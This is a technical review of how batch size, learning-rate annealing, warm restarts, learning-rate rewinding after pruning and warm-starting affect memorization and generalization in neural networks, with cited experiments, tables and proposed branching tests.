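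The critical batch size was near zero at the start of training, rose quickly and levelled off at around 4,096 documents, or 17 million tokens. Merrill and colleagues used these measurements to train a model whose batch size doubled twice, after 168 billion and 503 billion of 608 billion tokens. Its final training loss before annealing was 2.589, compared with 2.606 for a model that kept the small batch, and it needed 43% fewer updates. After annealing, the difference in loss shrank to 0.005. The model with the growing batch did slightly worse on a set of question-answering tasks.

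Merrill and colleagues expect the loss to spike immediately after any change in batch size, because Adam's running averages have to adapt. An experimenter who looked only at the first few hundred steps could mistake this spike for a sign of a fragile, memorized solution.

Predictions of the critical batch size from a common estimate of gradient noise were also too low by several orders of magnitude, and for the larger model they did not follow the same trend over training. A single noise scale may therefore not explain every effect of batch size.

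Merrill and colleagues measured loss and task performance, but not memorization. The most relevant measurements of memorization come from Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*. They trained language models with 1 billion weights on 83 billion tokens, including book excerpts that appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then gave each model the first 500 tokens of an excerpt and measured how much of the next 500 it reproduced.

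Models trained with larger batches reproduced more of their training text. The difference was greatest for excerpts that appeared more than 32 times, where increasing the batch size from 0.5 million to 2 million tokens raised the overlap with the true text by up to 0.15 on a scale from 0 to 1. This fits the idea that the noise from smaller batches hinders memorization. But all models saw the same amount of text, so the model with the largest batches made about 41,500 updates, while the one with the smallest made 166,000. Any weight decay would also have acted only a quarter as often.

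Each model also kept the same batch size throughout, so the experiment does not show what changing it partway through training would do. There is little direct evidence on batch size and memorization, and no one seems to have published a branching experiment that covers both.

### Annealing towards a memorized solution

In at least one setting, annealing can move a network towards memorization. *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally* (Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) trained small transformers to predict the next ball in a sequence, with each sequence drawn from one urn in a fixed training set. A memorizing network infers which training urn the balls probably came from, while a generalizing one counts the colours in the sequence, which also works for new urns.

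Suppose there are two training urns of red and blue balls, one with 90% red and one with 10%. After drawing red, red, blue, the memorizing method gives the 90% urn a probability of 0.9 and predicts red with a probability of 0.82. The generalizing method adds one to each count and predicts red with a probability of 3/5. The memorizing method predicts better on sequences from the training urns. On a new urn with 60% red balls, the probability it gives to the 90% urn would approach 1 as more balls were drawn.

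With a moderate number of training urns, networks often generalized first and then shifted towards memorization. Wurgaft and colleagues explain this as a trade-off between loss and complexity. In their model, the log-odds that a network favours memorizing after N training steps are

γN^(1−α) · ΔL − ΔK

where ΔL is how much lower the memorizing method's training loss is, ΔK is how much more complex it is (after a rescaling), and γ and α are constants fitted to the networks. The first term grows with training, so the memorizing method eventually wins if its loss is lower.

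At a constant learning rate, some networks stopped partway through this shift. Wurgaft and colleagues suspected, by analogy with the slow cooling of a physical system, that the networks needed a falling rate to settle into the lowest-loss solution. They repeated the experiment with a rate that rose during a short warm-up and then declined. These networks moved closer to the memorizing method, both on the urns and on a similar linear regression task.

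When training lasted longer, the shift stalled again even in conditions where annealing had worked over a shorter run. A slight change in the number of warm-up steps also weakened the effect considerably. Because the comparison was between whole runs with different schedules, it is hard to know how much of the effect came from the final decline in the learning rate and how much from the warm-up.

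If the explanation is right, annealing favours whichever solution has the lower training loss. In the urn task, that solution memorizes the training data, and in the patch experiment, it uses the patch. On ordinary photographs, classifiers usually generalize better after annealing. Whether annealing raises or lowers test accuracy would then depend as much on the task as on what the network had learned before.

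### Annealing and verbatim recall in language models

Language models could show a similar effect at the end of training, when the learning rate is low. *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026), a call for more research on how models change during training, cites findings that memorization scores spike at the end and that models gradually forget earlier text unless they see it again. But the model has also had the least time to forget text from the end of training, so the spike might have appeared at a constant learning rate too.

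Other measurements do not fit a simple late effect. In *Apertus* (2025), a report on a family of open language models, the models seem to have memorized book excerpts from the first 9 trillion tokens of training more strongly than those from the next 3 trillion. This difference concerns only weak traces, because the developers used a training method that suppresses verbatim recall, and overall recall was no higher than for text the models had never seen. *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) found that models in the Pythia family do much of their memorizing very early, before they show basic generalization, so this part of their memorization can't depend on annealing.

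A low rate can also slow memorization. *Unveiling Over-Memorization in Finetuning LLMs for Reasoning Tasks* (2025) compared five learning rates for fine-tuning a language model. The model memorized its new examples faster at a rate of 0.0002 than at 0.00005. At 0.000002, its accuracy on them was still below 70% after ten epochs. Lower rates also led to heavy memorization, but only after longer training. The patch experiment showed the opposite order, probably because all the rates here were low enough for the model to fit individual examples, so a higher rate let it fit them sooner.

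A direct test would copy a language model just before annealing and train both copies on the same text in the same order, lowering the learning rate for only one. The experimenter would then measure how well each copy recalled passages seen before the split and passages seen only after it. If annealing improved recall of the earlier passages without showing them again, the model had probably stored them already and noise had been obscuring them. If it improved recall of only the later passages, annealing would have helped the model store new text. A third copy, trained with a constant learning rate and a growing batch, would help show whether annealing had worked by reducing noise or by shortening the steps.

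## What do warm restarts and learning-rate rewinding show?

Gradually lowering the learning rate, or annealing it, lets a network's weights settle, and raising it afterwards disturbs them again. A **warm restart** keeps the weights, resets the rate to a high value and anneals it a second time. **Learning-rate rewinding** does much the same just after pruning has removed some of the weights. Researchers developed both methods to get better networks rather than to test what networks had learned. But if late training had trapped a network in a memorized solution, we might expect to see it escape in these experiments.

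### The cosine restart schedule

Loshchilov and Hutter (2016), in *SGDR*, lowered the learning rate along half a cosine wave and then jumped back to the top:

η = η_min + ½(η_max − η_min)(1 + cos(πT_cur/T_i))

Here T_cur is the number of epochs since the last restart and T_i is the length of the current cycle. With η_max = 0.05, η_min = 0 and a cycle of 10 epochs, the learning rate starts at 0.05, falls to 0.025 after five epochs and about 0.001 after nine, then returns to 0.05 at epoch 10.

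Performance often gets worse for a while after a restart and recovers as the learning rate falls, so Loshchilov and Hutter judged each run by the weights at the end of its last complete cycle. The table gives their median test errors over five runs of a large image classifier on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, a similar set of photographs in 100 classes.

| Schedule | CIFAR-10 error | CIFAR-100 error |
|---|---|---|
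| Three sudden cuts, no restart | 4.13% | 20.21% |
| One cosine decline over 200 epochs, no restart | 3.86% | 19.98% |
| Restart every 50 epochs | 4.17% | 19.99% |
| Cycles of 10, 20, 40 and 80 epochs | 4.03% | 19.58% |

The fair comparison for restarts is a single cosine decline, which has the same shape as each cycle. On CIFAR-10 the single decline did better than either restart schedule, while on CIFAR-100 the lengthening cycles did slightly better. The clearer benefit was speed, since runs with lengthening cycles reached good accuracy two to four times sooner than runs with sudden cuts in learning rate. Loshchilov and Hutter said they did not claim to have observed restarts helping a network escape a poor local minimum, though people often explain restarts that way.

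### Does a restart lead to a different solution?

Gotmare, Keskar and colleagues (2018), in *A Closer Look at Deep Learning Heuristics*, looked for the escape directly. They trained an image classifier on CIFAR-10 with learning-rate cycles of increasing length and saved its weights just before the restarts at epochs 30, 70 and 150. Along the straight line between the weights from epochs 70 and 150, the training loss rose well above its value at either end, and it did the same between epochs 30 and 150. The restarts had carried the network across a loss barrier, whereas in a run without restarts the loss fell almost evenly along the lines between saved weights, even for a pair 110 epochs apart.

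The barrier is weaker evidence of a new solution than it seems. Gotmare and colleagues also connected the two sets of weights by a path of two straight segments, training the point where the segments meet to keep the average loss low. The training loss stayed low along this path. But the same method also found low-loss paths between networks trained with different optimizers, batch sizes and starting weights, so such a path does not show that two networks have learned the same thing either.

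In the region between the weights from epochs 70 and 150, the training loss was higher than at the two ends, but the loss on held-out validation images was lower. Networks on the bent path fit the training images better than the two saved networks but generalized worse. A barrier in the training loss therefore does not necessarily separate a worse solution from a better one, and the networks on top of the barrier may generalize best.

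Gotmare and colleagues also compared the network's internal signals at epochs 150 and 155, just before and after a restart, and found little change, especially in the early layers. They concluded that the usual explanation, that restarts help the network escape local minima, is probably too simple. They also noted in passing that a single decline in the learning rate over the whole run had consistently worked well for them.

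A network could cross a barrier and still make the same predictions, so it helps to compare predictions too. Huang, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Snapshot Ensembles*, saved a network at the end of each of several cycles and averaged the snapshots' output probabilities. Averaging helps only if the snapshots make different mistakes. On CIFAR-100, averaging six snapshots of their largest network gave an error of 17.4%, compared with 19.3% for a single network trained for the same total time. Averaging six equally spaced snapshots from a run without restarts brought no improvement.

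Loshchilov and Hutter found a similar benefit. Averaging the predictions of the networks from epochs 30, 70 and 150 cut the error on CIFAR-100 from 19.6% to 17.8%, while averaging those from epochs 148, 149 and 150 did not help. Averaging helps only if the networks' predictions differ in useful ways, and a few more epochs at a low learning rate do not produce such differences.

The snapshots are still more alike than separately trained networks. For a smaller network on CIFAR-100, Huang and colleagues' ensemble of snapshots did about as well as an ensemble of only two networks, each trained in full from its own random weights. Keeping the weights at each restart also preserves useful progress from earlier cycles. When they drew new random weights at the start of every cycle instead, the largest network's ensemble had an error of 18.4%, one percentage point higher than when they kept the weights.

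Every snapshot in these experiments generalized, and most had about the same test error as the final network. The restarts changed what the network computes, but they produced different versions of a solution that worked on new photographs, so the change was not a move from memorization to generalization.

### When a restart undoes the fit

Restarts disturb some networks far more than others. In *Model Annealing*, Mohammadi Ruzbahani and Abouzadeh (2026) trained four kinds of image classifier on small labelled datasets, using either one cosine learning-rate cycle or four. They used SGD for ResNet-18 and AdamW for the other three. The table gives test accuracy after training on 10% of their CIFAR-100 training set (4,500 photographs).

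| Network | One cycle | Four cycles |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 43.0% | 33.3% |
| ConvNeXt | 20.2% | 20.7% |
| ViT | 22.3% | 21.7% |
| MLP-Mixer | 24.1% | 23.4% |

Restarts lowered ResNet-18's accuracy by an average of 3.2 percentage points across all datasets. For the other three networks, the average change was between −0.1 and +0.3 points, about as much as two runs of the same computation differed on the hardware used.

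They measured the disturbance in a related set of runs, in which the network also learned to imitate its own earlier snapshots after the first cycle. ResNet-18 classified 98% of its training images correctly on average before a restart. When the learning rate returned to its peak, that fell to between 26% and 45%, and the training loss rose from 0.13 to 2.54, most of the way back to the 3.76 at the start of training. The other networks lost at most 7 points of training accuracy. ResNet-18's weights moved by 42 to 140% of their norm from one snapshot to the next, compared with 6 to 32% for the others.

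These results suggest that a collapse in training accuracy after a restart is not a sign of memorization. ResNet-18 had the largest collapse, but with one cycle it generalized about twice as well as any of the other networks in the table. Restarts barely affected the fit of the three AdamW networks, which had more obvious symptoms of memorization. In 18 of their 33 configurations, validation accuracy was higher a quarter of the way through ordinary training than at the end.

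The peak rate is a more likely cause. Mohammadi Ruzbahani and Abouzadeh chose the rate that worked best when training from random weights, which for ResNet-18 was 1.6, the highest value they tried. A rate that suits an untrained network can be far too high for one that has just converged. Earlier experiments reported gains from restarting similar networks at rates of 0.05 to 0.2. ResNet-18 also differed from the other networks in its optimizer and normalization layers, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the peak rate.

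The length of the cycles also mattered. When the four cycles took 8/15, 4/15, 2/15 and 1/15 of the training time, ResNet-18 had long enough to recover in its second cycle and improved by 0.9 points. The last two cycles ended before it could recover, and the final snapshot was 6.5 points worse than the second. These runs also trained the network to imitate its earlier snapshots. Someone who tested a network soon after a restart could mistake an unfinished recovery for the loss of a solution.

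### Why a temporary rise in loss is ambiguous

The loss can rise after a restart even if the network stays at the same solution throughout. Take a one-dimensional bowl with curvature a, and suppose each gradient contains random noise with variance s². Once the weight has settled into a steady jitter around the bottom, its average loss above the minimum is

ηs²/(2(2 − ηa))

With a = 1 and s = 1, the excess loss is about 0.00025 at a learning rate of 0.001 and about 0.013 at 0.05, so raising the rate 50-fold makes it about 51 times as large. When the rate falls again, the weight returns to the bottom of the same bowl. The calculation is the same whether the bowl holds a memorized solution or a general one.

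A larger jump, like ResNet-18's, does mean that the network has stopped giving many of its earlier answers. It might have lost individually stored answers, the rule that covers the rest, or both, and the average training loss doesn't distinguish between them. The recovery is just as hard to interpret, because the training set hasn't changed and a network that forgets its stored answers at a high learning rate can store them again as the rate falls.

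Re-warming the learning rate can damage a language model's general ability. In *Continual Pre-Training of Large Language Models*, Gupta, Thérien and colleagues (2023) studied how to resume training on new text after a model has finished its original schedule. Loss on the old text rose at the start. To test whether the new data was responsible, they re-warmed a model with 410 million weights while continuing to train it on the original text. The loss still rose, and the model did not recover within the run.

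Ibrahim, Thérien and colleagues (2024), in *Simple and Scalable Strategies to Continually Pre-train Large Language Models*, also found that re-warming the learning rate raised the loss even when the data stayed the same. They proposed schedules that avoid this by holding the rate constant and annealing it only when someone needs a finished model.

These researchers tracked the loss on held-out text, where memorized training passages help little, so the rise mostly reflects a temporary loss of general predictive ability. Neither group measured verbatim recall, so we don't know whether re-warming also erased memorized passages at the same time, or erased them faster.

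### Three ways to retrain a pruned network

Pruning makes a trained network smaller by removing some of its weights, usually those closest to zero. This tends to reduce accuracy, so engineers train the remaining weights further to recover it. Renda, Frankle and Carbin (2020), in *Comparing Rewinding and Fine-tuning in Neural Network Pruning*, compared three ways to retrain. Suppose the original training lasted T epochs and the retraining lasts t epochs.

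| Method | Starting weights | Learning rate |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | From the end of training | The final, low rate throughout |
| Weight rewinding | From t epochs before the end | The original schedule for the last t epochs |
| Learning-rate rewinding | From the end of training | The original schedule for the last t epochs |

One of their image classifiers, ResNet-56, was originally trained for 182 epochs. The learning rate was 0.1 until epoch 91, 0.01 until epoch 136 and 0.001 after that. If retraining lasts 91 epochs, fine-tuning uses 0.001 throughout. Both kinds of rewinding use 0.01 for 45 epochs and then 0.001 for 46.

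This is close to a branching experiment. All three branches start from the same trained network with the same weights removed. Fine-tuning and learning-rate rewinding differ only in the learning rate and what depends on it. The two kinds of rewinding differ only in whether the surviving weights keep their late values or go back to earlier ones. Only the second comparison bears on whether late training leaves a network in a bad state.

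Renda and colleagues tested three image classifiers and a network that translates English into German. Before pruning, ResNet-56 had 93.5% accuracy on CIFAR-10, and ResNet-34 and ResNet-50 had 73.6% and 76.2% on ImageNet, a much larger set of photographs. They either pruned all at once or repeatedly removed 20% of the remaining weights and retrained.

At mild compression, all three methods recovered the original accuracy, and learning-rate rewinding often exceeded it. At stronger compression, weight rewinding lost less accuracy than fine-tuning on every network, and learning-rate rewinding matched or slightly beat weight rewinding. Fine-tuning remained less accurate than both kinds of rewinding whenever retraining lasted between 25% and 90% of the original training time. Rewinding the weights all the way to the start of training reduced accuracy.

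The most striking case was ResNet-50, which kept its full accuracy at 5.96-fold compression under learning-rate rewinding. This took eight rounds of pruning, each removing 20% of the remaining weights, which left about 17% (0.8⁸) of the original weights. Renda and colleagues recommend repeating the whole training schedule after every round, which increases the total from 90 epochs to 810.

Learning-rate rewinding's slight advantage over weight rewinding may simply come from extra training. Weight rewinding discards the last t epochs of training and repeats them, so the surviving weights receive no more updates than they did originally. Learning-rate rewinding keeps those epochs and adds t more. The difference grows with every round of pruning, because weight rewinding always returns to the same point in the original run. But weight rewinding does almost as well without the extra training,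 which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the choice of which weights to keep.

### The reproduction and its exception

*Reproducibility Study* (Mikler, 2021) repeated the CIFAR-10 image experiments with new code and got results within one percentage point of the originals. ResNet-110, a deeper version of ResNet-56, had 94.29% accuracy before pruning. After 89.3% of its weights were pruned in one step, it reached 93.74% with learning-rate rewinding, 93.73% with weight rewinding and 93.32% with fine-tuning. The ranking also held for ResNet-56 on CIFAR-100, which Renda and colleagues had not tried. Mikler did not repeat the ImageNet or translation experiments because they required too much computing.

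WRN-16-8 was the exception. It is a wider network with 11 million weights, more than six times as many as ResNet-110. When Mikler removed only a small share of its weights, learning-rate rewinding left it less accurate than before pruning. Gradual pruning removes a small share every round, so these accuracy losses accumulated, and learning-rate rewinding gave much lower accuracy than weight rewinding. Removing 30% of the weights per round instead of 20% made no real difference.

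Mikler suspects that larger networks overtrain more, and that an overtrained network is a poor starting point for retraining. If so, late training left WRN-16-8's weights in a worse state than earlier training did. But Mikler did not test this explanation, and the wide network also had a different learning-rate schedule, twice the weight-decay penalty and different normalization settings.

### Why learning-rate rewinding works

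Renda and colleagues did not investigate why rewinding the learning rate helps. Others have proposed three explanations, which partly answer different questions.

Le and Hua (2021), in *Network Pruning That Matters*, attribute rewinding's advantage over fine-tuning to the high learning rate itself. Other schedules with a high rate worked similarly well without repeating the original schedule. With a suitable schedule, randomly pruned networks could even outperform carefully pruned networks that had been fine-tuned in the usual way. *Optimizing Learning Rate Schedules for Iterative Pruning of Deep Neural Networks* (2022) also treats the learning rate as a way to improve pruning, separate from the choice of which weights to remove.

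With the same penalty on the weights, a higher learning rate also increases weight decay. In Mikler's runs, the ResNets retrained for 72,000 steps: 36,000 at a rate of 0.1, 18,000 at 0.01 and 18,000 at 0.001. The learning rate summed over these steps is 3,798, compared with 72 for fine-tuning at 0.001. Learning-rate rewinding therefore applied about 53 times as much total decay, which may account for some of its benefit.

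Gadhikar and Burkholz (2024) address the other comparison, between late and early weights, in *Masks, Signs, And Learning Rate Rewinding*. In their explanation, some weights start with the wrong sign, a large network can correct them during training, and weight rewinding undoes the corrections.

They proved this for a single neuron that outputs a·max(wx, 0), when the correct output is max(x, 0). If w is negative, the neuron is active only for negative x, where the correct output is zero. Training can then only shrink the neuron's output, and the neuron never learns to respond to positive x. Training succeeds only if a and w both start positive, which has a one in four chance when their signs are random.

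Extra inputs help because a neuron with ten inputs is active for some examples in which the first input is positive, even if the weight on that input starts negative. Training can then make this weight positive and shrink the others, so that pruning removes the nine useless inputs. If weight rewinding then restores a negative starting value, the neuron fails. Learning-rate rewinding keeps the corrected sign and succeeds whenever *a* starts positive, which is two of the four cases. Simulations of this neuron agreed with the theory.

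In image classifiers, the signs of the weights settled in earlier rounds of pruning under learning-rate rewinding but kept flipping under weight rewinding. The best evidence that signs matter comes from Gadhikar and Burkholz, who rewound the sizes of the weights but took the signs, and the choice of which weights to keep, from a network trained by learning-rate rewinding. The result matched learning-rate rewinding. So in these networks, late training had left something useful in the weights, much of it in their signs.

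The sign explanation alone can't account for learning-rate rewinding's advantage over fine-tuning, because fine-tuning also starts from the late weights and their corrected signs. A high learning rate could still help by making further sign corrections easier. Gadhikar and Burkholz also added a warm-up to each round and, in some experiments, rewound the normalization parameters, so their method differs slightly from the original.

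Azarian and Porikli (2021) describe a third mechanism in *Cascade Weight Shedding in Deep Neural Networks*. When they removed a small share of the weights from a trained ResNet-50, many of the others shrank almost to zero over the next few epochs. In one run, the network lost 55% of its weights in under five epochs, far ahead of the pruning schedule. This cascade appeared with SGD at a momentum of 0.9 but not at zero momentum.

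Azarian and Porikli suggest that fine-tuning fails because its learning rate is too low for the surviving weights to adapt to the rapid loss of other weights. Learning-rate rewinding would supply the higher rate, while weight rewinding would make the cascade milder by returning the network to a less trained state. If this conjecture is right, fine-tuning without momentum should close the gap, and rewinding should have no advantage in networks less prone to cascades, such as EfficientNet-b0 and MobileNetV3. They did not run either test.

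All three explanations could be partly right. Each requires the weights to move far after pruning, which a low learning rate prevents, so Le and Hua's results don't rule out the other two.

### Late weights and memorized answers

In most of these networks, retraining from the final weights worked at least as well as retraining from earlier weights. If late training had locked the networks into a harmful state, going back to weights from before that state should have given better results, but it clearly did so only for WRN-16-8. This evidence applies only to retraining on the same data with a schedule that includes high learning rates. The networks could still have entered a harmful state that a high learning rate can undo.

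These experiments don't show whether the late weights held a memorized solution or a general one, because all the networks already generalized before pruning and there was no memorizing group to compare them with. A network that recognizes 94% of new photographs may also have stored some of its training images individually, but none of the experiments measured memorization and generalization separately. A memorized solution might also retrain well, since the re-warmed networks in Lyle and colleagues' grokking experiment learned the rule after memorizing their training pairs.

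To make the difference visible, an experimenter could give wrong labels to 10% of the 50,000 training images in CIFAR-10, train a classifier until it reproduces nearly all of the wrong labels, and anneal the learning rate. The experimenter would then continue training one copy of the network at the low rate and restart others at several peak rates. Another copy would restart with a smaller weight-decay coefficient, to keep its decay per step the same as in the low-rate copy.

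The experimenter would score the 5,000 wrongly labelled images separately from the 45,000 clean ones, at short intervals after the restart and again after annealing. Suppose overall training accuracy falls from 100% to 90%. Accuracy of 90% in both groups would mean that the restart had disturbed everything equally, whereas 98% on the clean images and 18% on the wrongly labelled ones would mean that it had mostly removed memorized labels. Accuracy on held-out images would show whether the network had kept what it had learned that applies to new images.

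This experiment needs two controls. First, networks may be less confident about wrong labels, in which case any disturbance would change those answers first, whether or not memorization itself is fragile. Comparing each wrongly labelled image with a clean one that had the same loss before the restart would reduce this problem. Second, the network could memorize the wrong labels again as the learning rate falls. Training a second set of branches without the wrongly labelled images after the split would show whether the high rate erases memorized answers permanently or only disturbs them.

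The same planted labels could be used to test how much of the memorization in the late weights survives a full repeat of the schedule, which pruning experiments leave open. Weight rewinding can return a network to a point before it had stored most of the wrong labels, while learning-rate rewinding starts from weights that already contain them. If both networks are then retrained without the wrongly labelled images, any difference in how often they still give the wrong labels would show how much memorization survived.

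## What do loss-of-plasticity experiments show about earlier learning?

Warm restarts and learning-rate rewinding continue training on the same data. When the data change, a trained network often learns less from the new examples than a network with fresh random weights would. This reduced ability to fit new data or generalize from it is called **loss of plasticity**.

The definition covers two failures. A network may be unable to fit the new training examples, or it may fit them perfectly and still do worse than a fresh network on unseen ones. In *Slow and Steady Wins the Race*, Lee, Cho and colleagues (2024) call the first a loss of trainability and the second a loss of generalizability. A network that can't fit its new examples can't memorize them, so only a loss of generalizability could be a sign of memorization.

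### Networks that stop learning new tasks

In some tests of trainability, the network can only memorize individual answers. *Do Neural Networks Lose Plasticity in a Gradually Changing World?* (Liu and Mou, 2026) describes a common version, in which the experimenter keeps the same images but gives each one a new random label at the start of every task. According to Lee and colleagues, some networks gradually lose the ability to reduce their training loss on such tasks. This loss of ability means that the networks have become worse at memorizing.

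The best-known demonstration of lost plasticity, *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024), uses a long series of ImageNet tasks with real labels. In each task, a network learned to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses, before moving on to another pair. The networks classified up to 88% of test images correctly on early tasks. By the 2,000th task, they were at best slightly better than a linear classifier at every learning rate tried. Penalizing large weights prevented the decline for at least 5,000 tasks. Repeatedly resetting a small fraction of the least-used units to random values worked best.

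In a second experiment, a network learned to recognize five classes of CIFAR-100 photographs, then ten, and so on up to 100, while still training on the old classes. At first it was more accurate than networks trained from scratch on the same classes, but it fell behind after 40 classes, and by 100 its accuracy was 5% lower.

Dohare and colleagues measured test accuracy in both experiments, which can fall because a network fits its new examples poorly or because it fits them but generalizes badly. A fall to the level of a linear classifier suggests that the networks had largely stopped learning, but training accuracy would be better evidence.

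### The warm-start gap

In *On Warm-Starting Neural Network Training*, Ash and Adams (2019) isolated the loss of generalizability. When new data arrive, continuing to train an existing network, called a warm start, would take less computation than starting again. A warm start differs from a warm restart in that the data change. Ash and Adams trained networks to convergence on half of a dataset, then on the whole dataset, and compared them with networks trained on the whole dataset from random weights. The table gives some of their results for networks trained with the Adam optimizer and tested on images held out from training. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

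| Network and dataset | Fresh start | Warm start |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | 78.0% | 74.4% |
| ResNet-18, CIFAR-100 | 41.4% | 35.0% |
| ResNet-18, SVHN | 93.6% | 93.5% |
| Three-layer network, CIFAR-10 | 39.4% | 36.1% |
| Three-layer network, SVHN | 76.7% | 69.4% |
| Logistic regression, CIFAR-10 | 33.8% | 33.3% |

The warm-started networks generalized worse in most cases, even though they had more training in total. Warm-started and freshly initialized ResNet-18s both reached the highest possible training accuracy on CIFAR-10, so poor fit to the training data was not the reason. For logistic regression, whose loss has a single basin, warm starting lowered test accuracy by less than one percentage point on every dataset.

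Ash and Adams saved a ResNet-18 every five epochs as it trained on half of CIFAR-10, then trained each checkpoint further on the full dataset. Even a few epochs on half the data lowered the final accuracy.

To close the gap, Ash and Adams also tried three learning rates from 0.001 to 0.1 and four batch sizes from 16 to 128, in different combinations for the two rounds. Some warm-started networks did match fresh ones, but they took about as long to train, and their final weights had little correlation with their weights from the first round. Ash and Adams conclude that these networks had forgotten what they learned in the first round. The low correlation is indirect evidence of forgetting, since a network can keep many of its answers even when its weights change considerably.

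Lee and colleagues varied the first round more widely, with four kinds of network and four image datasets. They used between 10% and 100% of the images and gave random labels to up to half of them, then trained every network for 100 epochs on the full dataset with correct labels. Smaller and noisier first rounds led to lower test accuracy, although training accuracy was nearly perfect. Networks with less data in the first round still received the same number of updates, because the smaller datasets were repeated more often.

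### Shrink-and-perturb

Ash and Adams' remedy is to shrink all the weights and add a little random noise before training on the new data:

w ← λw + p

Here λ is a number between 0 and 1 (not the weight decay coefficient), and p is the noise. They tested it by adding 1,000 new CIFAR-10 images at a time to a ResNet-18's training set. With λ = 0.6, the network was as accurate as one retrained from scratch after every addition and trained much faster.

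They suggest that shrinking the weights works by balancing the gradients from old and new images. After the first round of training, the network is confident about the old images, so they produce much smaller gradients than the new ones. Shrinking makes the network less confident. In a network with three layers, ReLU units and no bias terms or normalization, multiplying every weight by 0.6 multiplies the logits by 0.6³, or 0.216. If there are two classes and the correct one's logit was 10 higher, the difference falls to 2.16, and the probability of the correct class falls from 0.99995 to 0.90. The gradient with respect to the logits is proportional to one minus that probability, so it becomes about 2,300 times larger.

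Shrinking this network's weights reduces all its logits by the same factor, so its top answer to every image stays the same. Shrinking therefore doesn't erase any memorized answers, but it changes how further training will affect them. Noise can erase answers, but when Ash and Adams used only a large amount of noise, training took much longer and the gap did not fully close. Shrinking only the last layer also failed.

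An ordinary penalty on the weights helped warm-started networks, but fresh networks with the same penalty still generalized better. *Recovering Plasticity of Neural Networks via Soft Weight Rescaling* (Oh, Park and colleagues, 2025) reports that most of its smaller warm-started networks did better than fresh ones when trained with a weight penalty. This seems to contradict the earlier result, but the fresh networks had no penalty, so the comparison mixes the harm from warm-starting with the benefit of regularization.

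### Re-warming in image classifiers

Lyle and colleagues tried to close the gap by raising the learning rate instead of changing the weights. They trained image classifiers for 70 epochs on 10%, 50% or 100% of CIFAR-10, then for another 70 epochs on the full dataset, using five seeds. The networks that had all the data from the start were the control. In every group, the learning rate fell during the first round and rose again for the second.

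When the experimenters held the norms of the weight matrices near their starting values, all three groups ended with the same test accuracy. Re-warming worked less well when they let the norms grow. The updates were about the same size in both versions, but with free norms they changed the network's internal signals less in the second round, as we would expect if the effective learning rate is what matters.

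Fixing the norm and re-warming the learning rate both helped. Performance was worse when the norm was fixed but the rate was not re-warmed, and worst when the norm was free and the rate declined steadily throughout. The re-warming did not have to coincide exactly with the arrival of new data. A schedule that re-warmed the rate five times closed the gap even though the new data arrived halfway through a cycle. In some versions with different rates for different layers, the second peak in the rate had to be higher than the first, and a peak ten times as high gave the smallest gaps.

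In the grokking version of this experiment, stronger weight decay is a possible confound. It is less of a concern here because Lyle and colleagues used Adam with its other settings at their defaults, which normally means no weight decay.

### Reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, an agent learns from rewards, and its training data change as its behaviour changes. Lyle and colleagues repeatedly raised and lowered the learning rate for agents learning to play Atari games, with mixed results.

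In the first set of runs, the agent took four steps in the game for every update to the network. The effect of cycling the learning rate varied across the 57 games. Overall, cycling did better than a constant rate or periodic resets of the network, and about as well as a single decline in the rate. The number of cycles made little difference to the final score. Lyle and colleagues infer that most of the benefit came from spending enough time at certain rates, rather than from raising the rate again late in training.

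In the second set, the network was updated at every game step, which makes learning less stable. Cycling the learning rate between 0.000001 and 0.0000625 worked better than holding it constant at either value in several games, but training became unstable in others, such as Seaquest. Stopping the cycles after the first 40 million frames and continuing at a low rate gave large and consistent improvements.

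These scores are weak evidence about memorization. An agent can score badly because it hasn't fit its data, because it has fit them but generalizes badly, or because its poor play gives it uninformative data. Finishing at a low learning rate also helped, so re-warming was only part of the remedy.

### What causes the gap?

The warm-start gap could come from a large weight norm, a low effective learning rate, memorized examples or features that don't suit the full dataset. The first two are hard to tell apart because normalization layers tie them together (*Normalization and Effective Learning Rates in Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). One way to separate them is to fix the norm and vary the learning rate, as Lyle and colleagues did. Their fixed-norm networks still did worse without re-warming, so the problem can occur without a large norm. Lee and colleagues also found no consistent relation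 between weight size and test accuracy after a warm start.

A low effective learning rate can't be the whole cause either. In Lyle and colleagues' experiment, the networks trained on all the data from the start followed the same schedule and did not fall behind. The networks trained first on the smaller dataset must have learned something from it that later updates were too small to replace.

Rescaling experiments show that the size of the weights can still affect later learning. Oh and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 for 100 epochs, then shrank the weights and biases in a way that multiplied every output by the same constant, which left test accuracy unchanged. After up to 50 more epochs, the rescaled networks exceeded their best accuracy from the first 100. Some of this gain may come from the extra training. If rescaling caused the rest, two networks that gave identical answers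 responded differently to further training, so their answers alone can't explain how they responded.

Their full method, soft weight rescaling, moves each layer's norm a small, fixed fraction of the way back to its starting value after every update. If a layer's norm has grown from 10 to 20, a fraction of 0.1 brings it down to 19. In warm-start tests, the method matched or beat the others for most networks. But it changes the norm, the confidence of the outputs and the effective learning rate together, so its success doesn't show which change was responsible.

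### Memorized examples or unsuitable features?

Lee and colleagues found that training on a small, repeated dataset or on random labels made later generalization worse. Memorization could explain this, because repeating a small dataset encourages it and a network can fit random labels only by memorizing them. But a small or mislabelled dataset also gives a network less to build good features from, which would explain the results equally well.

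In the second round of the same experiment, the networks trained on all the images again, with correct labels, and learned almost all of them. They must therefore have replaced nearly all the wrong answers they had stored, yet they still generalized worse than fresh networks. The stored answers themselves cannot explain this lasting harm, but the internal features that the networks developed to store them might.

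Other evidence also suggests that the damage comes from the features a network has learned rather than from images it has memorized. In Ash and Adams' experiment, just a few epochs on half the data did damage, and a network has probably memorized few individual images by then. Lyle and colleagues found that reducing the last layer's learning rate did not noticeably affect accuracy, provided the earlier layers kept their rate. The earlier layers compute the features, so this suggests that the second round of training has to change those features.

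*Transient Non-Stationarity and Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Igl, Farquhar and colleagues, 2020) found that temporary changes in an agent's data can permanently affect its internal representation and make it generalize worse. To counter this, the researchers repeatedly trained a fresh network to reproduce the current agent's behaviour and then replaced the agent with it, which improved generalization on two benchmarks. Since the new network starts by imitating the old one, the improvement probably comes from how it represents the task internally.

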